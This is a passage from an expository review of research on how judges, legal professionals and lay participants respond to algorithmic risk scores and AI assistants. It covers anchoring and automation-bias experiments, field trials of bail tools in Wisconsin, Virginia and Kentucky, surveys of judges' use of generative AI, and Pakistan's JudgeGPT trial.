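Paying people to agree with the program raised the share of changed answers from 7.6% to between 14% and 16%. In the strictest version, participants earned 10 pence for agreeing with the program, whether or not it was right. Disagreeing earned them 20 pence if they were right and cost them 50 pence if they were wrong, so it was worthwhile only for someone at least 86% sure that the program was mistaken. This group had the highest accuracy, 64.5%, because the program was better at the task than the people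 were. A judge who expects more blame for overriding a score than for following it has a similar incentive, which would make decisions less accurate if the score were less accurate than the judge.

### The pull of a number

A first number or suggestion tends to pull later judgments towards it, even if it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. In one experiment, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals throw a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who threw a low number gave an average sentence of about five months, compared with about eight months for those who threw a high number.

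Risk scores can act as anchors too. One pair of experiments used 40 of the Broward County defendants. In the first, people who saw the real COMPAS scores predicted reoffending correctly 51.0% of the time, compared with 54.2% for people who saw no scores, a difference that could be due to chance. A written warning that the scores might be biased against minorities, modelled on wording from Wisconsin's Supreme Court, made no significant difference. In the second experiment, the researchers lowered every score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, within the limits of the ten-point scale. The group that saw lowered scores rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, compared with 5.96 for the group that saw raised scores.

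Advice can change people's answers substantially without making them more accurate. If a tool leaves accuracy unchanged, that does not show that people ignored it.

This seems to conflict with Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' finding that people rarely changed their minds, but the tasks differed in two ways. Their participants had committed to an answer before they saw the forecast, whereas people in the anchoring experiment saw the score first. Their participants also answered only yes or no, which hides small shifts, since someone whose estimate of the risk drops from 80% to 55% after seeing the forecast still answers yes.

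In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested whether it matters if people make their own estimate before or after seeing an algorithm's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Green and Chen's participants estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they wrote down their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and then revised theirs. Those who saw the algorithm's estimate first, or never saw it, were less accurate.

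In another experiment that year, Green and Chen found that participants were more inclined to follow the algorithm when it rated a black defendant high-risk or a white defendant low-risk. A court that tracked only how often its judges agreed with a score could miss this pattern, because extra agreement in some cases can offset extra disagreement in others.

### Wrong advice before and after a person's own judgment

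Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. Researchers first documented it in fields such as aviation and medicine. To test for it, they have to plant errors in the output so that they know when a person should reject it.

Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain each judge three defendants after reading seven witness statements about each one. An earlier group of raters had confirmed that the statements about a given defendant all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group of participants saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it before giving their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first. Both groups could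 answer high, medium or low.

| | Saw the AI's assessment first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Own judgment correct where the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| *When confirming or modifying the wrong assessment:* | | |
| Chose the correct answer | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Chose "medium" | 46% | 43% |
| Chose the AI's wrong answer | 20% | 14% |

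When the AI was wrong, participants who wrote down their own judgment before seeing its assessment were initially nearly twice as likely to get the case right as those who saw the assessment first. They lost most of this advantage after they saw the assessment and had to confirm or modify their judgment. Their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's.

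Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong answer outright, but another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong because every statement pointed the same way. Some of them might have chosen "medium" without any AI, but the drop in the second group's accuracy suggests that the error moved many people part of the way towards the AI's answer. An audit that counts only how often officials accept a tool's errors would miss this effect and could make automation bias look rarer than it is.

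A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, used nine clearer cases, and the AI's assessment was wrong in three of them. Participants now rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average of 18.1, and people who judged after seeing it gave 28.2. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 before and 70.8 after.

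Seeing a wrong assessment first moved people's judgments 9 or 10 points in the wrong direction, but seeing a correct one first moved them only 2 to 3.5 points in the right direction, a shift that was not statistically significant. If these averages are accurate, showing the AI's assessment first does more harm than good when the AI is wrong in more than about 22% of cases. The AI in the experiment was wrong in 33% of cases. The threshold is uncertain because the benefit may be zero, but the best order depends on how reliable the tool is.

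Agudo and colleagues propose that a person decide first, that the AI then give a second opinion to flag possible mistakes, and that someone else resolve any disagreement. The third step matters most, because their participants did badly when they had to resolve the disagreement themselves. It would also be expensive, since a court would need a second official for every case in which the first official and the AI disagreed.

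### Lawyers, paralegals and police officers

Legal professionals might be harder to sway than the public because they can weigh a machine's advice against their own training and experience. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,019 people who had worked in law or law enforcement in the United States for *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*. Only 2.8% were judges; about 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% paralegals and 29% law enforcement officers, with some people in more than one group.

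In the first of three experiments, participants read profiles of eight Broward County defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then received a second estimate and could revise their own. Depending on the version, the second estimate supposedly came from a survey of people like themselves, from a judge with more than ten years' experience, or from an algorithm based on thousands of past records. The estimates were identical, so any difference in response came from the description of the source. Kennedy and colleagues measured how far people moved:

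weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who starts at 40%, receives advice of 60% and ends at 50% has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5.

In 79% of responses, the professionals gave the advice a weight below 0.5, so they mostly kept to their own view. They gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. An earlier experiment with the general public found the same 6% gap between algorithm and judge, with 72% of responses giving the advice a weight below 0.5. Professional experience seems to have made people slightly more attached to their own opinion, but no more suspicious of algorithms in particular.

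Participants' written opinions of algorithms often didn't match how they used them. One wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but changed their estimates to match the algorithm's exactly. Another wrote that "Algorithms are good" but gave the advice no weight. Trust in an algorithm can therefore differ from reliance on it, so surveys of judges' attitudes to AI are a poor substitute for observing how they use it.

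In the second experiment, participants imagined being a judge considering a search warrant in a robbery investigation, where a source had identified the suspect with 75% confidence. Support for the warrant was about 5% higher when the source was a facial recognition program than when it was an anonymous informant. An eyewitness who had looked through a book of mugshots had the same effect as the program.

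In the third experiment, the defendant had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The sentencing guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended only two. Participants chose sentences closer to two years when the advice came from a probation officer or the prosecutor than when it came from an algorithm or an experienced judge. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the probation officer and prosecutor may have seemed adversarial, which would make their recommendation of leniency more convincing. That would be a sensible use of what Goldman calls interests and biases, since a prosecutor who asks for a short sentence is unlikely to be acting out of bias against the defendant. An algorithm has no known leaning that its advice could contradict. Participants may also have been wary of the algorithm because courts in the United States do not yet use AI to recommend sentences.

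None of the three experiments tested whether people were right to follow the advice. Someone who moves halfway towards an estimate scores 0.5 whether the estimate is good or bad. Research on lawyers' efficiency has the same gap. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave some of 206 law students AI-written summaries of legal complaints, or AI highlighting within them, to see whether they would work more efficiently. A student who works faster with a summary may still miss what it left out.

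### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Few experiments measure how judges respond to AI advice. Kennedy and colleagues included fewer than 30 judges, too few to analyse separately. Some studies have models decide cases in place of judges, so their results don't show whether a judge would have followed the models. *Judge AI* took this approach, as did *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), in which three language models sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases that 123 retired judges had also decided.

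The comparison with the retired judges is also a weak test of the models. A sentence counts as more accurate the closer it is to the judges' average, and by that measure the models scored better than the typical judge. A program that always gave the average sentence would get a perfect score, even if judges as a group were far too harsh.

The largest recent experiment with serving judges took place in their own courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges in Pakistan to different kinds of training, with or without access to an AI assistant.

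Judges in a courtroom have more at stake than people in an online study, who lose at most a small bonus if they misjudge a defendant. Higher stakes could make judges check a score more carefully, but could also make them more eager to have one to point to if something goes wrong. The payments in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study suggest that the effect depends on what the judge expects to be blamed for.

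Jurors also deliberate together, whereas the participants in these experiments mostly decided alone. One juror who notices that a program's output contradicts the witnesses could persuade the rest. But if all twelve have seen the same misleading number before deliberating, their judgments of it are not independent, and discussion may only make them more confident.

Habitual use of a tool is the hardest thing for an experiment to reproduce. A participant who judges three defendants, one of them with a wrong AI assessment, has little time to get used to the tool. An official who has seen a hundred sound assessments may read the file less closely and miss the next error. Officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. In their first experiment, which imitated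 RisCanvi, only 17% of participants accepted the wrong assessment outright. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the officials' rate covers both right and wrong assessments and the experiment made the errors easy to spot.

An experiment's design can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to advice as depending partly on the experiment's design, and notes that people tend to stay consistent with their earlier decisions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people for an answer before showing them the advice, which gave them an earlier decision to be consistent with. Many courts give judges the score at the start, so the rate of changed answers in such an experiment may understate how much a score influences judges.

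## Field studies of risk scores given to judges

Some judges have received risk scores for more than twenty years, so researchers can study how they respond when a real person may go to jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort this research by three questions: whether a score predicts what defendants do, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A score may predict fairly well but still less accurately than judges, or it may predict better than judges but not change their decisions because they ignore it.

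Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between the recorded facts (X), what only the judge sees (U) and noise (ε). Ideally, a judge would use the score to weigh the recorded facts consistently, and would depart from the score only because of what the judge alone sees, not because of noise.

### How well scores predict

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a risk score. If fewer than 5% of defendants commit a violent offence, a program that predicts no violence for anyone is right more than 95% of the time but doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. Counting correct predictions also requires a cut-off between low and high risk. Lowering the cut-off misses fewer people who would offend but wrongly flags more who would not, so the choice depends on which error one considers worse.

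Most researchers therefore use the area under the curve (AUC), which needs no cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Suppose two defendants who missed court had scores of 5 and 3, and three who returned had scores of 4, 2 and 1. Matching each defendant who missed court with each who returned gives six pairs. The one who missed court has the higher score in every pair except the 3 and the 4, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

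A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Given one person who went on to have the predicted outcome and one who did not, these tools score the first person higher roughly two times out of three, compared with one in two for guessing. Another review, of nine tools used in sentencing, found AUCs from 0.42, worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so small samples probably explain some of the spread.

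The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a tool doubled every estimate of risk, its AUC would stay the same, but a judge would see a 40% risk where the true risk was 20% and might jail people needlessly. A calibration test, which compares predicted risks with actual rates, would expose the problem, because only 20% of the people given a 40% risk would miss court. Very few validation studies report calibration. Courts therefore know more about how well the tools rank people by risk than about how accurate the risk estimates are.

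### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The missing outcomes of jailed defendants can make a group of defendants look safer than it is, which researchers call the selective labels problem. For example, 200 people might have identical recorded facts and therefore the same score, but half of them have family nearby, which the judge knows and the record omits.

| | Family nearby | No family nearby | Total |
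|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Would miss court if released | 10 | 50 | 60 (30%) |
| Released by the judge | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Released and missed court | 9 | 10 | 19 (17% of those released) |
| Jailed, but would have missed court | 1 | 40 | 41 (46% of those jailed) |

A researcher who has only the records sees that 17% of the released people missed court. If the researcher assumes that the 90 jailed people would have behaved the same way, they would expect releasing them to add about 16 missed hearings, but it would actually add 41. The researcher would conclude that the judge had jailed 90 fairly safe people for no reason, when the judge had used U well.

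If the judge had instead jailed people for reasons unrelated to their risk, the two groups would be alike and the assumption would hold. So to know whether a program would beat judges, researchers first have to find out how much of what judges consider beyond the record is useful information.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict from the recorded facts who would miss court, the only risk New York law allows judges to consider at a bail hearing. The program was more sophisticated than the points systems most courts use.

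For the riskiest 1% of defendants, the program predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges still released 48.5% of them, and more than half of those released (56.3%) missed court. That rate is slightly below the prediction, so the judges may have picked out some of the safer defendants to release.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones to test whether judges knew about the risk and accepted it. Which judge hears a case in New York depends mostly on who is working in the courtroom at the time, so lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants. If judges ranked defendants by risk as the program does, a stricter judge would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge releases.

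Kleinberg and colleagues divided judges into five groups by leniency. Compared with the most lenient group, the second most lenient could have made all its extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from there, and the rest were of lower-risk people. Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 6.3 points.

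This comparison largely avoids the selective labels problem, because it only considers jailing more of the people whom lenient judges released, and their behavior after release was recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known figures require more guesswork. In their simulation, a program that made all the release decisions could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more missed court dates. To calculate this, they had to estimate how jailed people would have behaved if released, and they started by assuming that they would have behaved roughly like released people who were similar in the data.

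The table of 200 defendants shows how badly this assumption can fail. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gains remained under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see and the program could not. They also trained a second program to imitate the judges, using only the recorded facts. Releasing people in the order this program ranked them worked much better than the judges' own decisions. If the judges had mostly departed from the record because of useful facts in U, the imitation should have done worse, so noise seems to have outweighed those facts.

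According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the New York judges erred partly because of how they responded to the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and tended to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. A later analysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting a program decide the cases in which judges made such mistakes produced better results than having judges decide every case. Whether letting the program decide every case was also better depended on how one weighs jailing people against missed court dates.

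### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation replaces the judge, but courts give judges the score as advice. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of a risk score in real hearings. The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Staff calculated the PSA for each case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit.

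The judge chose between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit before going free. The printout with the scores also recommended one of the two. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial, about 40% of the total. Because staff calculated the recommendation even when the judge did not see it, their counts show how often the judge would have agreed with it anyway:

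| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Judge chose a signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

In these counts, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% of cases when shown it. The advice therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, which removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements. Bail became no more common overall, because the score made the judge harsher in some cases and more lenient in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that figure is the rate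 of agreement when the judge had not seen them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then tested whether the score reduced the judge's errors. An error could be a signature bond for someone who went on to miss court or commit an offence, or cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Court records do not reveal the unnecessary bail, because nobody knows how those people would have behaved. But chance decided when the judge saw the score, so both halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If fewer of them got a signature bond in one half, more of them must have had to post bail:

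change in unnecessary bail = share of good signature bonds without the score − share of good signature bonds with the score

In Imai and colleagues' published counts, people who received a signature bond and attended court made up 51.6% of cases without the score and 51.1% with it, so unnecessary bail rose by about half a percentage point. The share who received a signature bond and missed court rose from 23.1% to 23.3%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated records and a more precise method and found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new offences or violent offences.

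They also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation. No defendant's case in the trial was decided by the PSA alone, so the data give only a range of possible results, but the range was narrow enough to show that following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. The PSA recommended bail in 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. Llama 3, a language model given the same recorded facts, was also harsher than the judge.

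Whether that makes the PSA worse than the judge depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent offences, the judge's decisions were better if one unnecessary bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as one violent offence by a person released on a signature bond. Many people would put the ratio far lower, and at those ratios the trial doesn't show which is better. The harshness may also come from the county's rules. The scores don't include a bail recommendation; a separate set of rules, based on local policy and resources, turns them into one. More lenient rules would lead to less unnecessary bail from the same scores.

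### Why outcomes stayed the same

The results for the whole trial appeared four years after it ended. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the advice changed decisions more for some defendants than for others. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available to the judge, compared with 58% when it was not. Most of this difference was offset by more people receiving bail of $500 or less.

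New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases where the judge was given the score and 27% of cases where the judge was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. The tool had done better in Kentucky, where DeMichele and colleagues (2020), in *Public Safety Assessment*, tested it on 164,597 cases and found that it predicted about as well as the field generally expects. But the Dane County comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If the officials kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, the high scorers who were released would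 look safer than high scorers as a whole.

The other explanation is that bail itself made little difference to defendants' behaviour. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If the score changes the bail decision in 10% of cases, and 5% of those defendants respond to bail, the score can affect behaviour in at most 0.5% of all cases, which is too few to detect in a trial of a few thousand. The same would be true of an accurate score, so the unchanged outcomes are weak evidence about the quality of the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues' count of errors is better evidence, because it measures whether judges set cash bail for the right defendants and does not depend on bail changing behaviour.

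In January 2020, without waiting for any of these results, Dane County began providing the score in all eligible cases, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### How a trial's design can affect the judge

The 1,891 cases all came before one judge, who saw the score in about half of them. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might pay little attention to information that is missing every other time, and more attention to a score that comes with every file. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* turns this idea into a model. When the score contradicts the judge, the judge gives way with a probability of

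b + a × (share of past cases in which the judge saw the score)

Here b is the judge's basic willingness to follow the score and a is the effect of exposure. If b is 0.1 and a is 0.4, a judge who sees the score in half of all cases follows it in 30% of disagreements, and one who always sees it follows it in 50%. A field trial like the one in Dane County would then underestimate how much the score influences judges once a court adopts it fully.

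A trial could also overestimate a score's influence. If judges grow tired of warnings, for example, they may respond less as they see more high-risk scores, so a trial that shows the score only half the time would overestimate its effect. Judges may also lose confidence in a score after watching it fail, so the estimate also depends on how accurate the tool is during the trial.

In simulations based on the Dane County records, changing how often judges saw the score changed its estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. These simulations assume that judges behave as the model describes, which nobody has yet tested on real judges. Imai and colleagues looked for signs that seeing the score in one case affected later decisions and found none. But their test only reshuffles the order of the cases, so it cannot detect the effect of seeing the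 score half the time.

An experiment could avoid the problem by giving some judges the score in every case and never giving it to others. This design requires many judges, as in the Pakistani experiment with an AI assistant.

### Virginia and Kentucky

Most other field studies use existing court records. In 2003 Virginia introduced a tool that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied it and found, according to a summary by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that judges often departed from the recommendations and that the tool's influence declined over time. Judges were more lenient than the tool advised with some defendants, depending on their age, marital status and employment, but departed towards longer sentences for black defendants. In a tentative simulation, following every recommendation would have led to fewer and shorter prison sentences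 but slightly more reoffending.

A newer study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions is more favourable to the tool. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid jail, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms fell by almost a month on average. But judges rejected the tool's recommended alternatives to jail more often for black defendants than for similar white ones.

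Yi-Jen Ho, who led the study, also concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. When the tool recommended an alternative punishment, about 14% of people reoffended if the judge accepted the recommendation, compared with 25.7% if the judge jailed them instead. Ho's conclusion requires that jail made people more likely to reoffend. But the judges chose whom to jail, and they may have recognised some people as riskier than their scores suggested. In that case, the gap would be evidence that their overrides were well founded. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

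The largest reported effect comes from Kentucky, where a study by Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases (described in Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024, *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*). This is compatible with the small average effect in Dane County. The judge and the tool mostly agree when a defendant's record makes the decision clear, so advice can matter most in borderline cases, and an average over all cases understates its effect there.

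Albright suggests that judges follow a lenient recommendation because they expect to be blamed less if the defendant commits a crime. Ozer and colleagues tested this expectation in survey experiments where people read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In the first experiment, people blamed the judge about 9% more if an algorithm had recommended probation than if the judge had decided without advice, and about 6% more if the algorithm had recommended prison. The second experiment found no significant differences. So a score may offer judges little protection from blame, but judges who believe it protects them could still behave as Albright describes.

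### Which overrides help

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges improve bail decisions when they override an algorithm. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Angelova and colleagues looked for the reason in case-file details that the algorithm had not used. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult, and these details did help predict misconduct before trial. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which also sounds like a sensible reason but does little to predict misconduct.

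The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people, and what distinguishes them may not hold elsewhere. Still, the finding is relevant to Lange's rule that a user may depart from a reliable system because of a relevant fact the system did not consider. A judge could easily regard an out-of-state address as such a fact. To learn whether the address is relevant, the judge would need to see how earlier defendants with out-of-state addresses behaved after release, and a single judge rarely has enough cases to tell.

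### Whether judges follow scores too readily

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Judges in Wisconsin, in Virginia and in Angelova and colleagues' study all often overrode their tools. The Virginia tool's influence also declined, when one would expect it to grow if judges were becoming dependent on it. Laboratory studies in which people shifted their judgments towards a score may therefore overstate the danger of over-reliance in court.

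Much of the field evidence is weak, however. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe both reductions as small, but this one would be large if the tools caused it. The meta-analysis rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias, so nobody can be confident that the tools caused the reduction.

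Courts often adopt a score as part of a wider reform, which makes the score's own effect hard to measure. After Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, introduced the PSA in 2014, judges used less money bail and released more people on a promise to return, with no increase in missed court dates or new crimes. Arnold Ventures, which funded the development of the PSA, reports these results in *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release*, which describes a study of more than 60,000 people by the research organisation MDRC. The county also trained its judges and changed its policies at the time, so the study cannot show how much of the change came from the score.

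Frequent overrides are poor evidence of appropriate reliance, because a judge who overrides 30% of recommendations at random still accepts 70% of the wrong ones. A low override rate is also poor evidence of over-reliance, because people may agree with recommendations they would have reached alone. The judge in Dane County, for example, made decisions that matched 70% of recommendations without seeing them. Officials in Catalonia rarely disagree with the RisCanvi program, but without a similar comparison, nobody knows how often they would have reached the same rating alone.

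How much judges should override an algorithm also differs from court to court. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have made fewer mistakes by overriding the algorithm less. In Dane County, a judge who stopped overriding the PSA's recommendations would have imposed unnecessary bail more often.

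## Generative AI in judges' chambers: surveys and a national trial

Courts adopt risk scores officially, so researchers can study them through court records. But judges often start using language models on their own, so researchers can usually find out only by asking the judges.

### How many judges use language models

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed US federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and the 60% figure that Williams cites comes from their survey. In December 2025 they emailed a questionnaire to 502 judges, randomly sampled from 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 answered.

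Of these, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most widely used were the AI research feature in the legal database Westlaw (38.4%) and ChatGPT (28.6%). About 30% of judges used AI for legal research, and 15.5% used it to review documents. Only two judges said they used AI to draft orders or other filed documents, and two said they used it to make decisions.

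These figures depend on the wording of the question. Fifteen judges who had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly, then ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Some may not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

Judges also don't always know whether their staff use AI. About 40% said that others in their chambers used it for legal research, but several wrote that they weren't sure. One described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI memo were fake. That clerk told the judge, but when a clerk uses AI without saying so, the judge can rely on it unknowingly. Only 20.4% of the judges formally prohibit AI in their chambers, and 24.1% have no official policy.

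Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at 9 percentage points. This covers only random sampling error and assumes that the judges who answered resemble the 390 who did not. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to respond to a survey about it. If the judges who did not respond were half as likely to have used a tool, the share among all 502 would be about 38% instead of 62%. The bias could also run the other way, since a judge who uses AI may prefer not to admit it, especially after news reports about invented citations in other judges' orders.

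State courts seem to use less AI, though the figures aren't directly comparable. LawSites' *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports that 17% of respondents said their court was using generative AI in a 2025 survey of 443 judges and court staff by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts. Because the question was about the court, this figure may leave out judges who use ChatGPT privately. In April 2026 Michael Navin, a consultant at the National Center, still described adoption by judges as "real, but it's early", the legal newspaper Minnesota Lawyer reported.

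The National Center also interviewed 13 state and federal judges in late 2025. All of them used generative AI, but the interviewers had picked early adopters, so the interviews don't show how common its use is. The judges named saving time as the main benefit, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*. Law360 reported that they saved the most time on administrative work, such as planning training events and drafting speeches, where an error is unlikely to hurt a litigant. They all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". This is a weak safeguard against unreliable information, because a judge can make every decision personally and still base one on a false statement of the law.

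Some governments now plan to provide such tools themselves. In June 2026 the British government announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales and had a backlog of 80,200 cases at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*. On 10 June, New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) described the assistants as "yet to be developed", with trials to follow in "highly controlled environments".

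How hard the assistants' work will be to check depends on the task. New Law Journal lists case management, listing and administration, but the Ministry of Justice's description in Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court* includes research and case analysis. Mistakes in legal research may never be noticed, whereas a mistake in a hearing list is soon discovered when somebody turns up on the wrong day.

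### How JudgeGPT finds its answers

Pakistan has tested an AI assistant for judges on a national scale. Mehmood and colleagues worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. Most of the opinions come from a database that Pakistani judges already used for drafting.

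The team cut every document into passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with some overlap so that a sentence at a boundary keeps its context. When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT picks search terms, ranks the passages by how well their words match those terms, and takes the top ten. It sends these and the question to a language model, with a hidden instruction to cite only cases from the material supplied. The answer includes footnotes that link to the passages.

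A judge can therefore quickly check whether a cited case exists and supports the point. But the footnotes don't help a judge find a precedent that the search missed, perhaps because it uses different words for the same idea. The opinions in the collection end in 2024, and some judges were still using JudgeGPT in May 2026. Unless the team added newer decisions, the tool would also have missed recent precedents.

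JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which is now several generations old. An appendix on costs lists these models as in use from August 2024, five months after the first judges got access, and lists no earlier model. A current model would probably answer better, so the trial is more useful as evidence of how judges use an assistant than of how well an assistant can perform.

### What training changed

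The trial covered 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, who had volunteered for a course. Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Average logins | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT with general training | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General training only | 182 | – | – |

The averages are estimates that adjust for differences between the judges. The targeted course had six evening lectures, in which judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT and learned to check its answers against the sources. The general course covered technology and law but not how to use JudgeGPT. The groups are unequal in size because demand was high and the academy wanted more judges in the targeted course.

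The totals probably exaggerate the effect of the targeted course, because many of its judges started up to eleven months before the others. After 40 weeks of access, judges with targeted training had sent just over 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for judges with general training. Some of the early prompts were for course assignments that required AI. But the gap kept widening long after the three-week course ended, so the assignments can't explain all of it.

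In March 2025, 692 people logged in at least once. By May 2026 that number had fallen to 234, out of 1,531 accounts. Judges may have found the tool less helpful than they had hoped, or switched to newer commercial tools.

As in Kennedy and colleagues' experiments, trust and reliance did not change together. Both groups with access became more supportive of AI in judicial work than the group without, by about 0.22 points on a four-point scale. The increase was practically the same in both groups, although one used JudgeGPT four times as much.

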